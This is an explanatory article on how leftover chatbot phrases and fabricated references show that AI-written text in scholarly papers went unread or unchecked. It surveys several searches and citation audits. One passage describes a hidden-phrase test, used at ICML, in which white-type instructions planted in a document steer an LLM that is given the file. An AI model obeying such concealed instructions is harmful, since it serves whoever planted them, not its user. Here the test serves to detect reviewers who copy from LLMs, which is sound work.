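# Evidence that people pass along AI output without reading it

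## What shows that nobody read a piece of AI text?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have copied text from AI systems into research papers, peer reviews, court filings, product listings and reports. Outsiders usually cannot tell how carefully anyone read the text first, but some of these documents contain words that almost any reader would have removed.

One such document is a paper about lithium batteries, *The three-dimensional porous mesh structure of Cu-based metal-organic-framework* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It went online on 17 February 2024 in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, a journal owned by Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers. The paper's introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", followed by a colon and, with no space, the first sentence about batteries. The opening words are a chatbot's reply to somebody who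 had asked it for an introduction.

### Who should have seen the sentence

The paper has five authors. Its contribution statement credits two with the original draft and two others with "review & editing". The journal received the manuscript on 8 November 2023 and a revised version on 29 January 2024, and accepted it on 16 February. In that time an editor and peer reviewers would normally have examined it. Production staff then typeset it, and authors normally get page proofs to approve.

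People outside this process noticed the sentence about a month after publication. The Star's *Flood of ‘junk’* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, dates the uproar to March and says several experts considered such embarrassing cases rare and unlikely at the most prestigious journals. In *ChatGPT writes the first sentence of an ElsevierConnect article*, Harris (2024) quotes a post by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who searches the literature for such phrases. Cabanac asked how the coauthors, editor-in-chief, reviewers and typesetters had all missed the sentence.

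Elsevier said it regretted the situation and was investigating how the sentence could have "slipped through", according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*. Its policy allowed authors to draft with AI if they declared it on submission, but the paper contains no such declaration. Harris found the paper still unretracted at the end of July 2024. The journal had retracted it by late November, according to Glynn (2024), *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*.

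A close reader would have noticed other mistakes besides that sentence. Zhang and colleagues cite a reference 49, but their list stops at 40. They also write that lithium ions move more slowly through the ordinary separator than through theirs, but the figure they give for the ordinary one is about twice as high. People make mistakes like these without AI, but they make it harder to believe that everyone read the paper closely and just missed one odd line.

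The citations are some evidence that someone did read the text. The paragraph that opens with the chatbot's greeting has numbered citations to fifteen works, two of them in the same sentence as the greeting. Someone probably went through the paragraph adding them, but may have looked only at the ends of the sentences.

### Why chatbots write such things

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text. A chatbot is an LLM with a conversational interface that developers train further to answer as a helpful assistant would, so everything it produces is a message to the user. If the user wanted an introduction to a paper, the introduction is only part of that message, and somebody has to separate it from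 the rest.

A preamble such as "Certainly, here is" introduces what follows. Glynn, who works at a health sciences library and collects suspected cases, compares the manner to a customer service professional's. Refusals and apologies appear because developers train chatbots to turn down some requests and to acknowledge missing information. Another Elsevier paper from the same spring contained the words "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information". Placeholders, such as a bracketed "insert date here", stand in for facts that the user had not supplied.

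Chatbots often warn users about their knowledge cutoff with a phrase like "As of my last knowledge update". They do this because an LLM's training data ends at some date, and without a web search the system has no information on later events. The news site 404 Media found this phrase in scientific papers, followed by months and years that matched the dates of ChatGPT's actual updates. A human author is unlikely to have written those dates by chance.

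Leftover chatbot text means words that a chatbot addressed to its user, or labels from its interface, that remain in a finished document. One such label is "Regenerate response", from a button that ChatGPT used to have. People copied it along with the answer when they selected too much of the page.

LLMs also invent things because they write by predicting likely text, which need not be true. Glynn quotes OpenAI researchers who described predicting the next word as "only a proxy" for what they wanted their models to do. LLMs are especially prone to inventing references, because the form of a reference is so regular. An LLM can combine surnames from the right field, a real journal, a believable title and a recent year into a fabricated reference, which is a citation to a paper, case or report that does not exist. A chatbot that searches the web can look up a source before citing it, but the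 problem persists. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) described a steep rise that year in tips about papers and books with fake references.

### What each kind of sign proves

Using an LLM, copying its output unedited, failing to check it, and failing to read it are different things that are easily confused. Using an LLM is ordinary and mostly permitted. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier asks authors to declare which tool they used and why, and holds them accountable for the work. Copying unedited text may break a disclosure rule, but a person can read a passage carefully and decide to change nothing. A passage is unchecked if nobody verified its claims or sources, whether or not somebody read it, and unread if nobody read it before passing it on.

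Leftover chatbot text is the strongest evidence that a passage went unread. No author wants it in the paper, recognising it takes no expertise, and deleting it takes a second. If it is still there at publication, by far the most likely explanation is that nobody who could have deleted it read the passage that contained it.

A search for suspicious phrases also finds papers that have a good reason to include them, such as papers about chatbots that quote chatbot output. When David Crotty, a publishing executive, searched a curated database for "Certainly, here is" for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, most of the articles he found were about ChatGPT. (How often unread AI text reaches print is disputed.) To exclude such papers, Glynn checked every search result by hand and discarded those where the context justified the phrase. An author working in a second language might also read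 a paper through and miss a stray phrase, particularly a two-word button label in the middle of a paragraph. That explanation is less plausible for the first sentence of an introduction, and even less so for an HIV paper in the journal *Medicine*, in which Glynn found three separate reminders to consult more recent literature.

Occasionally AI text stays in an article even after somebody has seen it. A paper on a class of cholesterol drugs for treating COVID-19 contained a knowledge-cutoff warning. The journal issued an erratum, but according to Glynn the warning remained in the article. Inattention might explain why the warning was published, but not why it was still there after the correction.

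Someone can also read a chatbot's answer without reading the document it ends up in. In the comments under Crotty's post on The Scholarly Kitchen, one participant relayed an explanation for a suspect paper. Its writers had supposedly asked ChatGPT for a summary, decided it wasn't good enough, and pasted it in by accident. This is hearsay, and another participant had heard a different version, but it could happen. In that case, somebody read the text in the chat window and rejected it, and then nobody read the paper.

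Leftover text is evidence only about the passage that contains it. The battery paper's first sentence shows very little about whether anyone read the results section, and nothing about whether the experiments took place. A document with no leftover text may also have gone unread, because a person who deletes the greeting and pastes in the rest without reading it leaves no trace. This is one reason why Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, told Scientific American that the visible cases were "probably only the tip of the iceberg".

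A fabricated reference shows that nobody looked the source up, but not necessarily that nobody read the text, since even an attentive reader may find an invented source plausible. In November 2025 a pharmacology journal published a paper criticising websites where scientists comment on published work. According to Retraction Watch, it cited an article by Ivan Oransky that Oransky never wrote. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, which reports on such matters, so a reader would expect to find an article by him in the reference list. Somebody had to search for the article to discover that it didn't exist. A commenter on Crotty's post described doing this kind of check on a manuscript they had recently handled, and two of its five sources were fake.

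In a hidden-phrase test, the investigator adds an instruction to a document for an LLM to include a chosen phrase in its output. The instruction is hidden from human readers, for example in white type, but an LLM given the file receives it. If a peer review of the document then contains the phrase, and the phrase is unusual enough to rule out coincidence, the reviewer almost certainly gave the document to an LLM and copied at least part of the answer. The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, ran such a test on their reviewers. The test is good evidence of copying but poor evidence that a reviewer did not read the copied text, because the phrase has to be innocuous enough that a reviewer could read it, think nothing of it and leave it in.

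AI detectors are the weakest evidence that nobody read a text. They estimate, from statistical patterns in the wording, how likely it is that an LLM wrote it. Scientific American called them unreliable in 2024, but even a perfect detector would establish only where the words came from. Counts of words that chatbots favour have the same limit. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, estimated from the sudden spread of words such as "intricate" and "meticulous" that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023 may have involved an LLM, but many of their authors may have read every line. Bik told AFP, as The Star reports, that AI translation tools can be invaluable to researchers whose first language is not English, herself included.

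All these signs are indirect. An investigator can test attention more directly with a seeded error, a mistake deliberately placed in the material to see whether the reviewer notices it. Catching the error is good evidence that the reviewer read the passage, but a reviewer who misses it may have read the passage without knowing enough to see the mistake.

### A skipped reading and a missing step

Even when it is certain that nobody read a passage, the published document doesn't show whether someone was supposed to read it and didn't, or whether nobody was ever given that job.

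A sentence can be published in an academic journal without any of the editors, reviewers or others meant to check the article having had the task of reading it. According to Crotty's account on The Scholarly Kitchen, reviewers who receive a revised manuscript may look only at the sections where they asked for changes and miss whatever else the authors added. Authors can also insert text at the proof stage, after peer review has ended. Most journals send typesetting to outside companies, and many assume the work was done properly and do not check each final version themselves. A copyeditor commenting on the post said that when journals do not hire copyeditors, nobody reads the manuscript from start to finish.

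Sometimes there may be no author to read the text. A 2023 paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* contained the "Regenerate response" label. Cabanac suggested in Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) that a paper mill, a business that sells author slots on scientific papers, might be responsible. This was a guess, and the corresponding author did not respond to requests for comment. But if someone buys a place on a finished paper, there may well have been no author in the usual sense to read it. Outside academia, the process can leave out reading by design, as when a seller's software requests product descriptions from an LLM and posts the answers straight to a shop.

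What could have prevented the error depends on whether someone skipped the reading or nobody was assigned to do it. Somebody who skips a reading may need more time, a better reason to care, or a check on whether they read the text. None of that helps if there was no assigned reader, in which case the organisation has to appoint one. The difference also limits the possible explanations. Automation complacency, roughly the lax monitoring of a machine that usually works, can explain the error only if monitoring was someone's job. Human oversight, in which a person is supposed to examine an AI system's output and can correct or stop it, can fail because that person skips the reading, even when the organisation has filled every post.

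Only records such as successive drafts, tracked changes and the list of who had to approve what can settle which of the two happened. Crotty urged the journals concerned to audit where the chatbot's language had entered. For the battery paper, that would mean comparing the November manuscript, the January revision and the proofs. If the sentence was there in November, the reviewers had it from the start. If it first appeared in the proofs, they never had a chance to see it, and the authors and whoever was responsible for the final version are at fault.

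## How often does leftover chatbot text reach published papers?

People who search for leftover chatbot text have found it in hundreds of scholarly publications, out of the millions that have appeared since ChatGPT's release. Cabanac, Glynn and Artur Strzelecki, a professor at the University of Economics in Katowice, Poland, have published counts of what they found. The counts are good evidence that such text gets into print, even at well-known publishers. They don't reliably show how many authors paste in AI text without reading it, because an author can do that without leaving a telltale phrase.

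### Searching for the phrases

People find leftover chatbot text by searching a database of papers for words that chatbots often produce and scientists hardly ever write, then opening the results to see why the words are there.

By October 2023, according to Retraction Watch, Cabanac had posted more than 30 papers containing "Regenerate response" on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. That count excludes predatory journals, which charge authors and do little or no reviewing. He had also found nine papers with the phrase "As an AI language model, I". A reader of the Retraction Watch article added a paper about moving a mouse pointer with hand gestures. Its abstract, the part of a paper people are most likely to read, ends with "using these modalities regenerate response".

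Cabanac does not object to the software itself. He is not a native English speaker and sometimes uses the translation program DeepL. "I look at the result and I correct the mistakes," he told Retraction Watch.

Strzelecki searched Google Scholar for several phrases, including "As of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time", and kept only papers that neither mentioned ChatGPT nor declared its use. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that the button label alone appeared more than a hundred times. Strzelecki then looked separately at journals in the top half of the citation ranking in Scopus, a curated database, and found 89 papers with leftover text. *As of My Last Knowledge Update* (Price, 2025) reprints the abstract of his study, which was published in *Learned Publishing*. Most of the papers Strzelecki identified were in medicine and computer science, and other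 researchers had already cited many of them.

Glynn keeps a collection of suspected cases called Academ-AI. His November 2025 analysis covers the first 768, which come from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks. Besides a few fixed phrases, he looks for "I" and "you", which chatbots often use for themselves and their users and which stand out in a technical paper. One paper about routing data between vehicles includes a request for details of two abbreviations: "please provide them so that I can offer more specific insights".

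The same paper can appear in all three counts, so they can't be added together. The searchers also looked for different phrases and stopped at different dates.

### Papers that are about ChatGPT

In March 2024, people were posting alarming results online from searches for leftover chatbot text. Crotty argued on The Scholarly Kitchen that many of the hits were meaningless. Many of the searches used Google Scholar, which collects almost anything that looks like a research paper, including preprints, book chapters and files on personal or obscure websites. Crotty repeated the searches in Dimensions, a more selective database, and limited the results to research articles published after November 2022.

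Ten articles contained the phrase "Certainly, here is", and eight of them were about ChatGPT. Six contained "As of my last knowledge update", and four of those were about ChatGPT. All three articles containing "I don't have access to real-time data" were about ChatGPT or AI. Excluding the articles about these topics left four suspicious papers among nearly 5.7 million, or 0.00007%.

Crotty made a second estimate from Retraction Watch's list of 77 items. He removed 32 book chapters, preprints and conference papers and gave the failure rate as 0.00056%. This looks like a slip, because 0.00056% of 5.7 million is 32, the number of items he removed. The remaining 45 give a rate of about 0.0008%, which is still tiny.

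Manual screening answers the part of Crotty's objection about false hits. In a study of chatbots, the phrase usually appears in a quotation or a table of responses, but in the battery paper it interrupts the authors' own text. Anyone who opens the papers can see the difference, and Glynn checked every result this way. Strzelecki excluded all papers that mention ChatGPT, which is a cruder way to remove false hits. It also loses some real cases, such as a paper whose authors properly declared their use of ChatGPT but left its button label in the text. His count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high in this respect.

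The criticism is fair for searches without such a screen. Scientific American acknowledged that one phrase search it reported could not filter out studies of AI models, and that the databases included more than peer-reviewed articles. Strzelecki also found a few of the phrases in papers from before ChatGPT, mostly in dialogue quoted by qualitative researchers.

Crotty's other point, that the cases are rare, still holds after the screening. If all 768 of Glynn's examples were among Crotty's 5.7 million articles, they would make up only about one in 7,400. The real proportion is lower, since Glynn kept collecting for more than a year after Crotty wrote and included conference papers and textbooks. However, Crotty's figure of four was too low even for the phrases he chose, because his database had not yet indexed the two Elsevier papers that started the argument.

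### What the collection contains

Glynn sorted the examples by the features that gave them away. For the first 500, the shares include these:

| Feature of the text | Share of the first 500 examples |
|---|---:|
| Advice to consult more recent or authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| Addressing the user as "you" | 13.8% |
| The label "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| The chatbot calling itself a language model | 8.6% |
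| A warning that it lacks access to some data | 8.6% |

One example can have several of these features. Advice to look for newer sources is more than twice as common as statements identifying the text as a chatbot's. This may be because a tired reader can mistake the advice for an author's own caution, whereas "as an AI language model" is hard to misread. Glynn similarly says that a conversational tone or a stray "I" may not make reviewers think of AI. But he thinks knowledge-cutoff warnings should alert any editor to a problem, even one who has never used a chatbot.

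About one in five of the first 500 cases came from a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text. Across all 768, Glynn found that undeclared AI text seemed to appear in journals with higher citation scores and publication fees than their peers. He finds this troubling because these journals should have the money and expertise to catch it.

That comparison does not establish that expensive journals are more careless. A journal that publishes thousands of papers a year has many more chances to enter the collection than one that publishes thirty, and readers probably look harder at prominent journals. Comparing carelessness would require the number of cases per paper, after an equally thorough search of every journal. Still, Glynn's finding shows that some better-known journals print this material too.

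### Three papers

The article in *Radiology Case Reports*, an Elsevier journal, described the treatment of a four-month-old girl with injuries to two blood vessels that supply the liver. The injuries were iatrogenic, meaning medical treatment had caused them. One sentence begins "In summary, the management of bilateral iatrogenic" and then, without a noun or full stop, turns into a chatbot's apology for having no "patient-specific data, as I am an AI language model".

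A reader could notice something wrong with this sentence without knowing anything about chatbots, because it is ungrammatical. It is also absurd in a case report, since the purpose of a case report is to present one patient's data and this passage is an expression of regret that the data are unavailable. The article had eight authors, and a commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that they had apparently returned the page proofs without noticing the sentence either.

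The journal later removed the article. It said that the use of generative AI breached its policy but was not the reason for the removal. The case therefore belongs among the retracted papers in Glynn's collection, but it is not an example of a retraction because of leftover text.

The *PLOS ONE* paper, published in March 2024, compared traditional teaching with blended learning, which combines classroom and online instruction. Its reference list contained the phrase "Regenerate response", which prompted a check of the whole list. Of the 76 references, 18 appeared not to exist, and the journal retracted the paper in April. According to the retraction notice, the authors said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant, which doesn't easily explain why the paper contained the label of a ChatGPT button.

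The label indicates that someone copied part of the list from a chatbot's page and that nobody read that part carefully afterwards. Apparently nobody looked up the 18 references during peer review, copyediting or typesetting either. Glynn observes that the fabricated references might never have been discovered if the authors had copied slightly less of the page.

A 2023 paper in *Toxins*, an MDPI journal, also contained "Regenerate response". The paper tested injections of botulinum toxin in women with an underactive bladder. Unusually, the authors explained the error. They said in the correction that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of "newly added content" and had failed to remove the label "in their haste".

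If this is true, the authors wrote the content themselves and asked the chatbot only to improve the language. But a language model can change a sentence's meaning while correcting its grammar, and only someone who reads the result will notice. The authors evidently did not read to the end of what they pasted. The words "newly added" also suggest that the passage was added during revision. If reviewers had asked for the addition, they had more reason to examine it than any other part of the new manuscript.

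The authors blamed haste after the mistake had become public, and people explain most mistakes that way. Still, haste fits the evidence better than the idea that they had read the label and decided to keep it.

### What publishers do afterwards

Publishers rarely correct these papers. Glynn found that they had corrected or retracted 15 of the first 500 (3%). They retracted six, formally corrected five and stealth-corrected five, with one paper corrected both ways. Corrected papers were also a very small minority in the analysis of all 768.

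A stealth correction is a change that a journal makes to a published article without announcing it. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as a threat to scientific integrity. Stealth corrections also lower the counts of leftover chatbot text, because later searches won't find a phrase that the journal has deleted, and only someone who saved the original article can show that it was there.

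Formal corrections and retractions came a median of 104 days after publication. Retractions were quicker than other corrections, at 50 days compared with 120, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. One retracted paper, an article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, had no telltale phrase. It had AI-generated figures, including an anatomically impossible rat, and the journal retracted it within three days.

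Glynn judged that only one of the five formal corrections brought the article into line with its publisher's policy on declaring AI. *Toxins* deleted the label but added no declaration. *Resources Policy*, an Elsevier journal, put the chatbot's text in brackets. The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* announced that it had updated a paper's acknowledgements to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found no such disclosure in the paper, and the AI text was still there.

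Few of these notices help explain how the text got into the papers. Four of the 11 formal notices named ChatGPT. When *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* retracted the contaminated-land paper in which Cabanac had spotted the button label, it referred only to "nonstandard phrases".

### How seldom authors disclose AI use

The rate is the number of published papers with leftover chatbot text divided by the number of published papers whose authors used AI for the writing. Nobody has a list of the papers written with AI, because authors hardly ever disclose that they used it.

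The best evidence on disclosure comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), which examined the policies of 5,114 journals, all from the most-cited quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 prohibited it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and the rest had no policy that He and Bu could identify. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

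He and Bu then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for such disclosures. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, 76 disclosed the use of AI for writing assistance, or about one in a thousand. The proportion rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu used word patterns to estimate how much of the literature was AI-generated. For the first quarter of 2025, their estimate was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed AI use. They describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use, but they did not identify those papers. Their method estimates the AI-generated share of a large group of texts and cannot determine whether a particular paper is part of that share.

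The count of 76 may also be somewhat low. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few want it only in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it. The full-text sample also leaned towards open-access publishers, whose papers were easier to obtain. These problems could change the ratio a good deal without making disclosure common. In The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn said there is no objectively correct way to do such an analysis. Glynn thought He and Bu had done better than some because they checked their estimate with several methods, but questioned how they had sorted the different uses of AI.

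Authors who do not disclose AI use may still have read the text. A paper counts as undisclosed even if its author only asked a chatbot to polish a paragraph, checked every sentence and forgot to mention it. He and Bu could not distinguish this from having a chatbot write the paragraph. They suggest that some authors do not disclose because they do not know the rules or are unsure how much use requires a declaration, and others because they fear that reviewers will think less of their work.

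### Why the counts give no rate of non-reading

Even with a perfect list of AI-assisted papers, the number of cases in print would not reveal how many authors had skipped the reading. A case becomes visible only after three things have happened, and each has its own probability:

- *u* is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain pasted text nobody read before submission.
- *b* is the chance that such text contains a telltale phrase.
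- *g* is the chance that the phrase survives the gatekeepers, meaning the editors, reviewers and others who examine the paper after its authors.

The share of AI-assisted papers in which searchers can find a phrase is then

observed rate = *u* × *b* × *g*

Suppose there are 200,000 AI-assisted papers and searchers find leftover chatbot text in 1,300 of them, an observed rate of 0.65%. Both counts are made up, but the first is realistic. He and Bu cite a report in *Nature* that about 14% of the 1.5 million biomedical abstracts indexed in 2024, or about 210,000, contained words characteristic of LLMs.

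*u* is 0.65% divided by the product of *b* and *g*. The table gives *u* for gatekeepers who catch nothing (*g* = 1) and for those who catch half of the phrases (*g* = 0.5).

| Chance that unread text contains a phrase (*b*) | Unread share (*u*) if *g* = 1 | Unread share (*u*) if *g* = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 65% | impossible (130%) |
| 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | about 3% | 6.5% |

The same 1,300 cases could arise whether most AI users paste without reading or about 3% do. The only limit the example sets is that *b* times *g* must be at least 0.65%, because *u* cannot exceed 100%. A very low *b* and strict gatekeepers therefore cannot both be right, which is why one entry is impossible.

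Better counting would still leave *u* uncertain. If searchers missed half of the cases and the true number was 2,600, every figure for *u* in the table would double. The uncertainty about *b* has a larger effect, changing *u* twentyfold between the top and bottom rows.

One could try to measure *b* by asking a chatbot for several thousand introductions and summaries and counting the answers that contain a telltale phrase. But the result would hold only for that chatbot and those requests. *b* also depends on how people copy. Someone who copies without reading will pick up the greeting and the button label if they select the whole page, but not if they select only the middle paragraphs.

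Published papers contain only the leftover phrases that editors missed, and outsiders do not see the manuscripts that editors rejected or corrected. An editor-in-chief who commented on The Scholarly Kitchen reads every submission and had recently noticed a handful that seemed to come from an LLM, because the sentences were bland and had no clear meaning. So *g* is probably below 1 at journals like that one, which would make the values of *u* in the middle column too low.

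The formula also assumes that every leftover phrase comes from unread text. A few authors read the passage but miss the phrase, and counting them as non-readers shifts the estimate of *u* in the opposite direction.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because *b* has probably fallen. "Regenerate response" was a button label in early versions of ChatGPT, and authors can't copy it now that it has been removed. Warnings about a chatbot's last knowledge update are also less necessary when it can search the web. Suppose that 13% of 200,000 AI-assisted papers contain unread text, *g* is 1, and *b* falls from 5% to 1%. The number of cases would drop from 1,300 to 260, even though authors read no more than before. If the share of papers with unread text rose to 30%, there would still be only 600 cases, fewer than half the original number.

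People also learn which phrases give them away. Glynn expects some authors to put a little effort into disguising AI text when they should put a lot into checking it. Light proofreading is enough to remove a chatbot's greeting, but it may not expose an invented reference. Publishers can also lower the counts. Crotty recommends that they run automated checks for common chatbot phrases at several points before publication, since authors can add text after the first submission. Such checks would keep embarrassing sentences out of print and lower *g*, but finding a phrase like "Certainly, here is" would not make anyone read the rest of the text.

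## What do invented references show about checking?

Counts of leftover chatbot text don't show what share of papers contain unread AI text, partly because unread text often contains no telltale phrase. References are easier to audit because a database search usually shows whether the cited work exists, whatever the wording around it. A typical paper has dozens of references, and auditors can count both how many they checked and how many failed. They can also run the same search on papers from before ChatGPT for comparison. Invented references are therefore the best-measured trace of unchecked AI text.

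Audits of millions of papers leave little doubt that authors cite non-existent works far more often than in 2022. But the audits' estimates of the rate vary widely, and none can show whether the authors read their own papers.

### Subtracting the ordinary errors

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the researchers took a 10% sample of its recent papers.

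Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases. This matched 95.1% of the references. They used an LLM to exclude entries that were probably not academic works, then extracted the remaining titles again in case the software had cut them in the wrong place. That left 1.54% without a match, and they found some of those in Google Scholar.

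Some of the references still unmatched are real. Databases lack some works, and software garbles some titles. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it:

estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none today (both figures are made up). Subtracting would give an estimate that 0.4% of today's references are invented, but it would not show which ones.

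| Archive | References checked | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data stop in August, so the estimate is partly a projection that assumes the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and they appear to have scaled up PubMed Central's count from the 10% sample.

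They call the estimate conservative, but it depends on ordinary errors staying at the old rate. If authors now cite more blog posts and software documentation, and the LLM fails to exclude them all, the share of unmatched references will rise even if no references are invented. This probably doesn't explain most of the rise. The rise appears in all four archives, although their references come in different formats. Among arXiv's subfields, those with more signs of LLM writing have higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. The author names in the invented references were also 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile.

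Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1. Both increases were larger on SSRN, at 7.4 and 2.0 points respectively. If paper mills were producing most of the invented references, we would expect more papers to be full of them. Zhao and colleagues think it more plausible that authors accept a mix of real and invented references from an LLM without fully checking them.

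### Why the counts differ

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The Lancet audit found a much lower rate of fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues found in the same archive. It found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The papers average about 51 references each, so roughly 0.01% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025, which is more than 20 times as high.

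Most of the gap probably comes from the rule for counting a reference as invented. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database assigns to each article it lists. That excluded 23% of all references, and probably many of the invented ones, since a non-existent article has no number of its own. A commenter on Retraction Watch suggested that some invented references have a number only because a publisher's software matched them to the nearest real article. Topaz and colleagues then looked for references whose number belonged to a different work, filtered out formatting problems, and counted a reference as fabricated only if they couldn't find its title in any of four databases.

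When three reviewers checked 500 entries, 91% of the references the system had called fabricated really were. Nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed, so the Lancet figures are best read as a minimum.

Whether a study reports the share of references or the share of papers affects the result as much as its rule for calling a reference fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) examined 50 survey papers about LLMs and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked. They made up 0.14% of those references but appeared in four of the papers, or 8%. Survey papers have very long reference lists, so a survey is more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference even if its authors are no more careless.

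Fields differ too. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references whose titles it could not closely match, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. More than half were real academic works, and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid: 136 had wrong details and 603 were untraceable. Overall, 1.07% of papers had at least one invalid reference. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

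Papers at language technology conferences, whose authors study LLMs, also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of the papers at the most recent event.

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) tried to cover all fields. The company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, while 22 were fine and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly seven million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

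The count of 65 is probably too low for the sample, since the tool rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk and nobody checked those by hand. The extrapolation is less certain because five large publishers may not resemble the rest. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the company Digital Science told *Nature* that smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest rate, using a wider definition that also counts real works cited with a substantially wrong author list. It found at least two bad references in roughly one in twenty papers at the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and USENIX Security. Xu and colleagues found at least one bad reference in only 0.57% of USENIX Security papers, averaged over six years. They compared only titles, so they would miss a real title with invented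 authors.

The one-in-twenty figure also depends on a tool that can raise false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested the same tool, RefChecker, on 104 references from three documents. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. The test was small, and the conference audit ignored minor discrepancies such as a wrong year, so the audit's error rate may be much lower.

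| Audit | Papers | Counted as a bad reference | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives | Title without a match, above the pre-LLM level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August) |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | Identifier belongs to another work and title not found | One in 458 papers |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | No close title match, confirmed by hand | 1.61% of papers |
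| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | Work not found by hand | About 1.6% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Work not found, or authors substantially wrong | About 5% of papers have at least two |

None of these is the true rate of invented references in science. The audits' results differ much less on the trend, because each audit applies the same rule to every year.

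### Bad references from before ChatGPT

People cited nonexistent works long before they had chatbots. A 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper in another conference's 2021 proceedings. Xu and colleagues checked those proceedings and found no such paper.

Authors also copy references, including mistakes, from one another. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper about a method called AugMix in 16 papers at three conferences. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplied the wrong title, so an author could have repeated the mistake without using an LLM or another author's reference list. The error may have begun there. Either way, nobody compared the reference with the paper itself, so the repeated mistake is good evidence that authors didn't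 check the reference, but no evidence that they used AI.

At the conferences Xu and colleagues studied, this older problem is still a large part of the total. If the average for 2020 to 2024 had continued, 0.89% of papers in 2025 would have had an invalid reference, more than half of the 1.61% they found.

An audit can also produce false results. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in the same 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the work from the papers' source files and withdrew the result. The first program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text turned valid identifiers into broken ones. None of the 939 references it had flagged turned out to be fabricated.

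The first program also missed real fabrications. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted no references. Some would have been hard to catch anyway. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but an invented author list and an altered title, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have accepted it.

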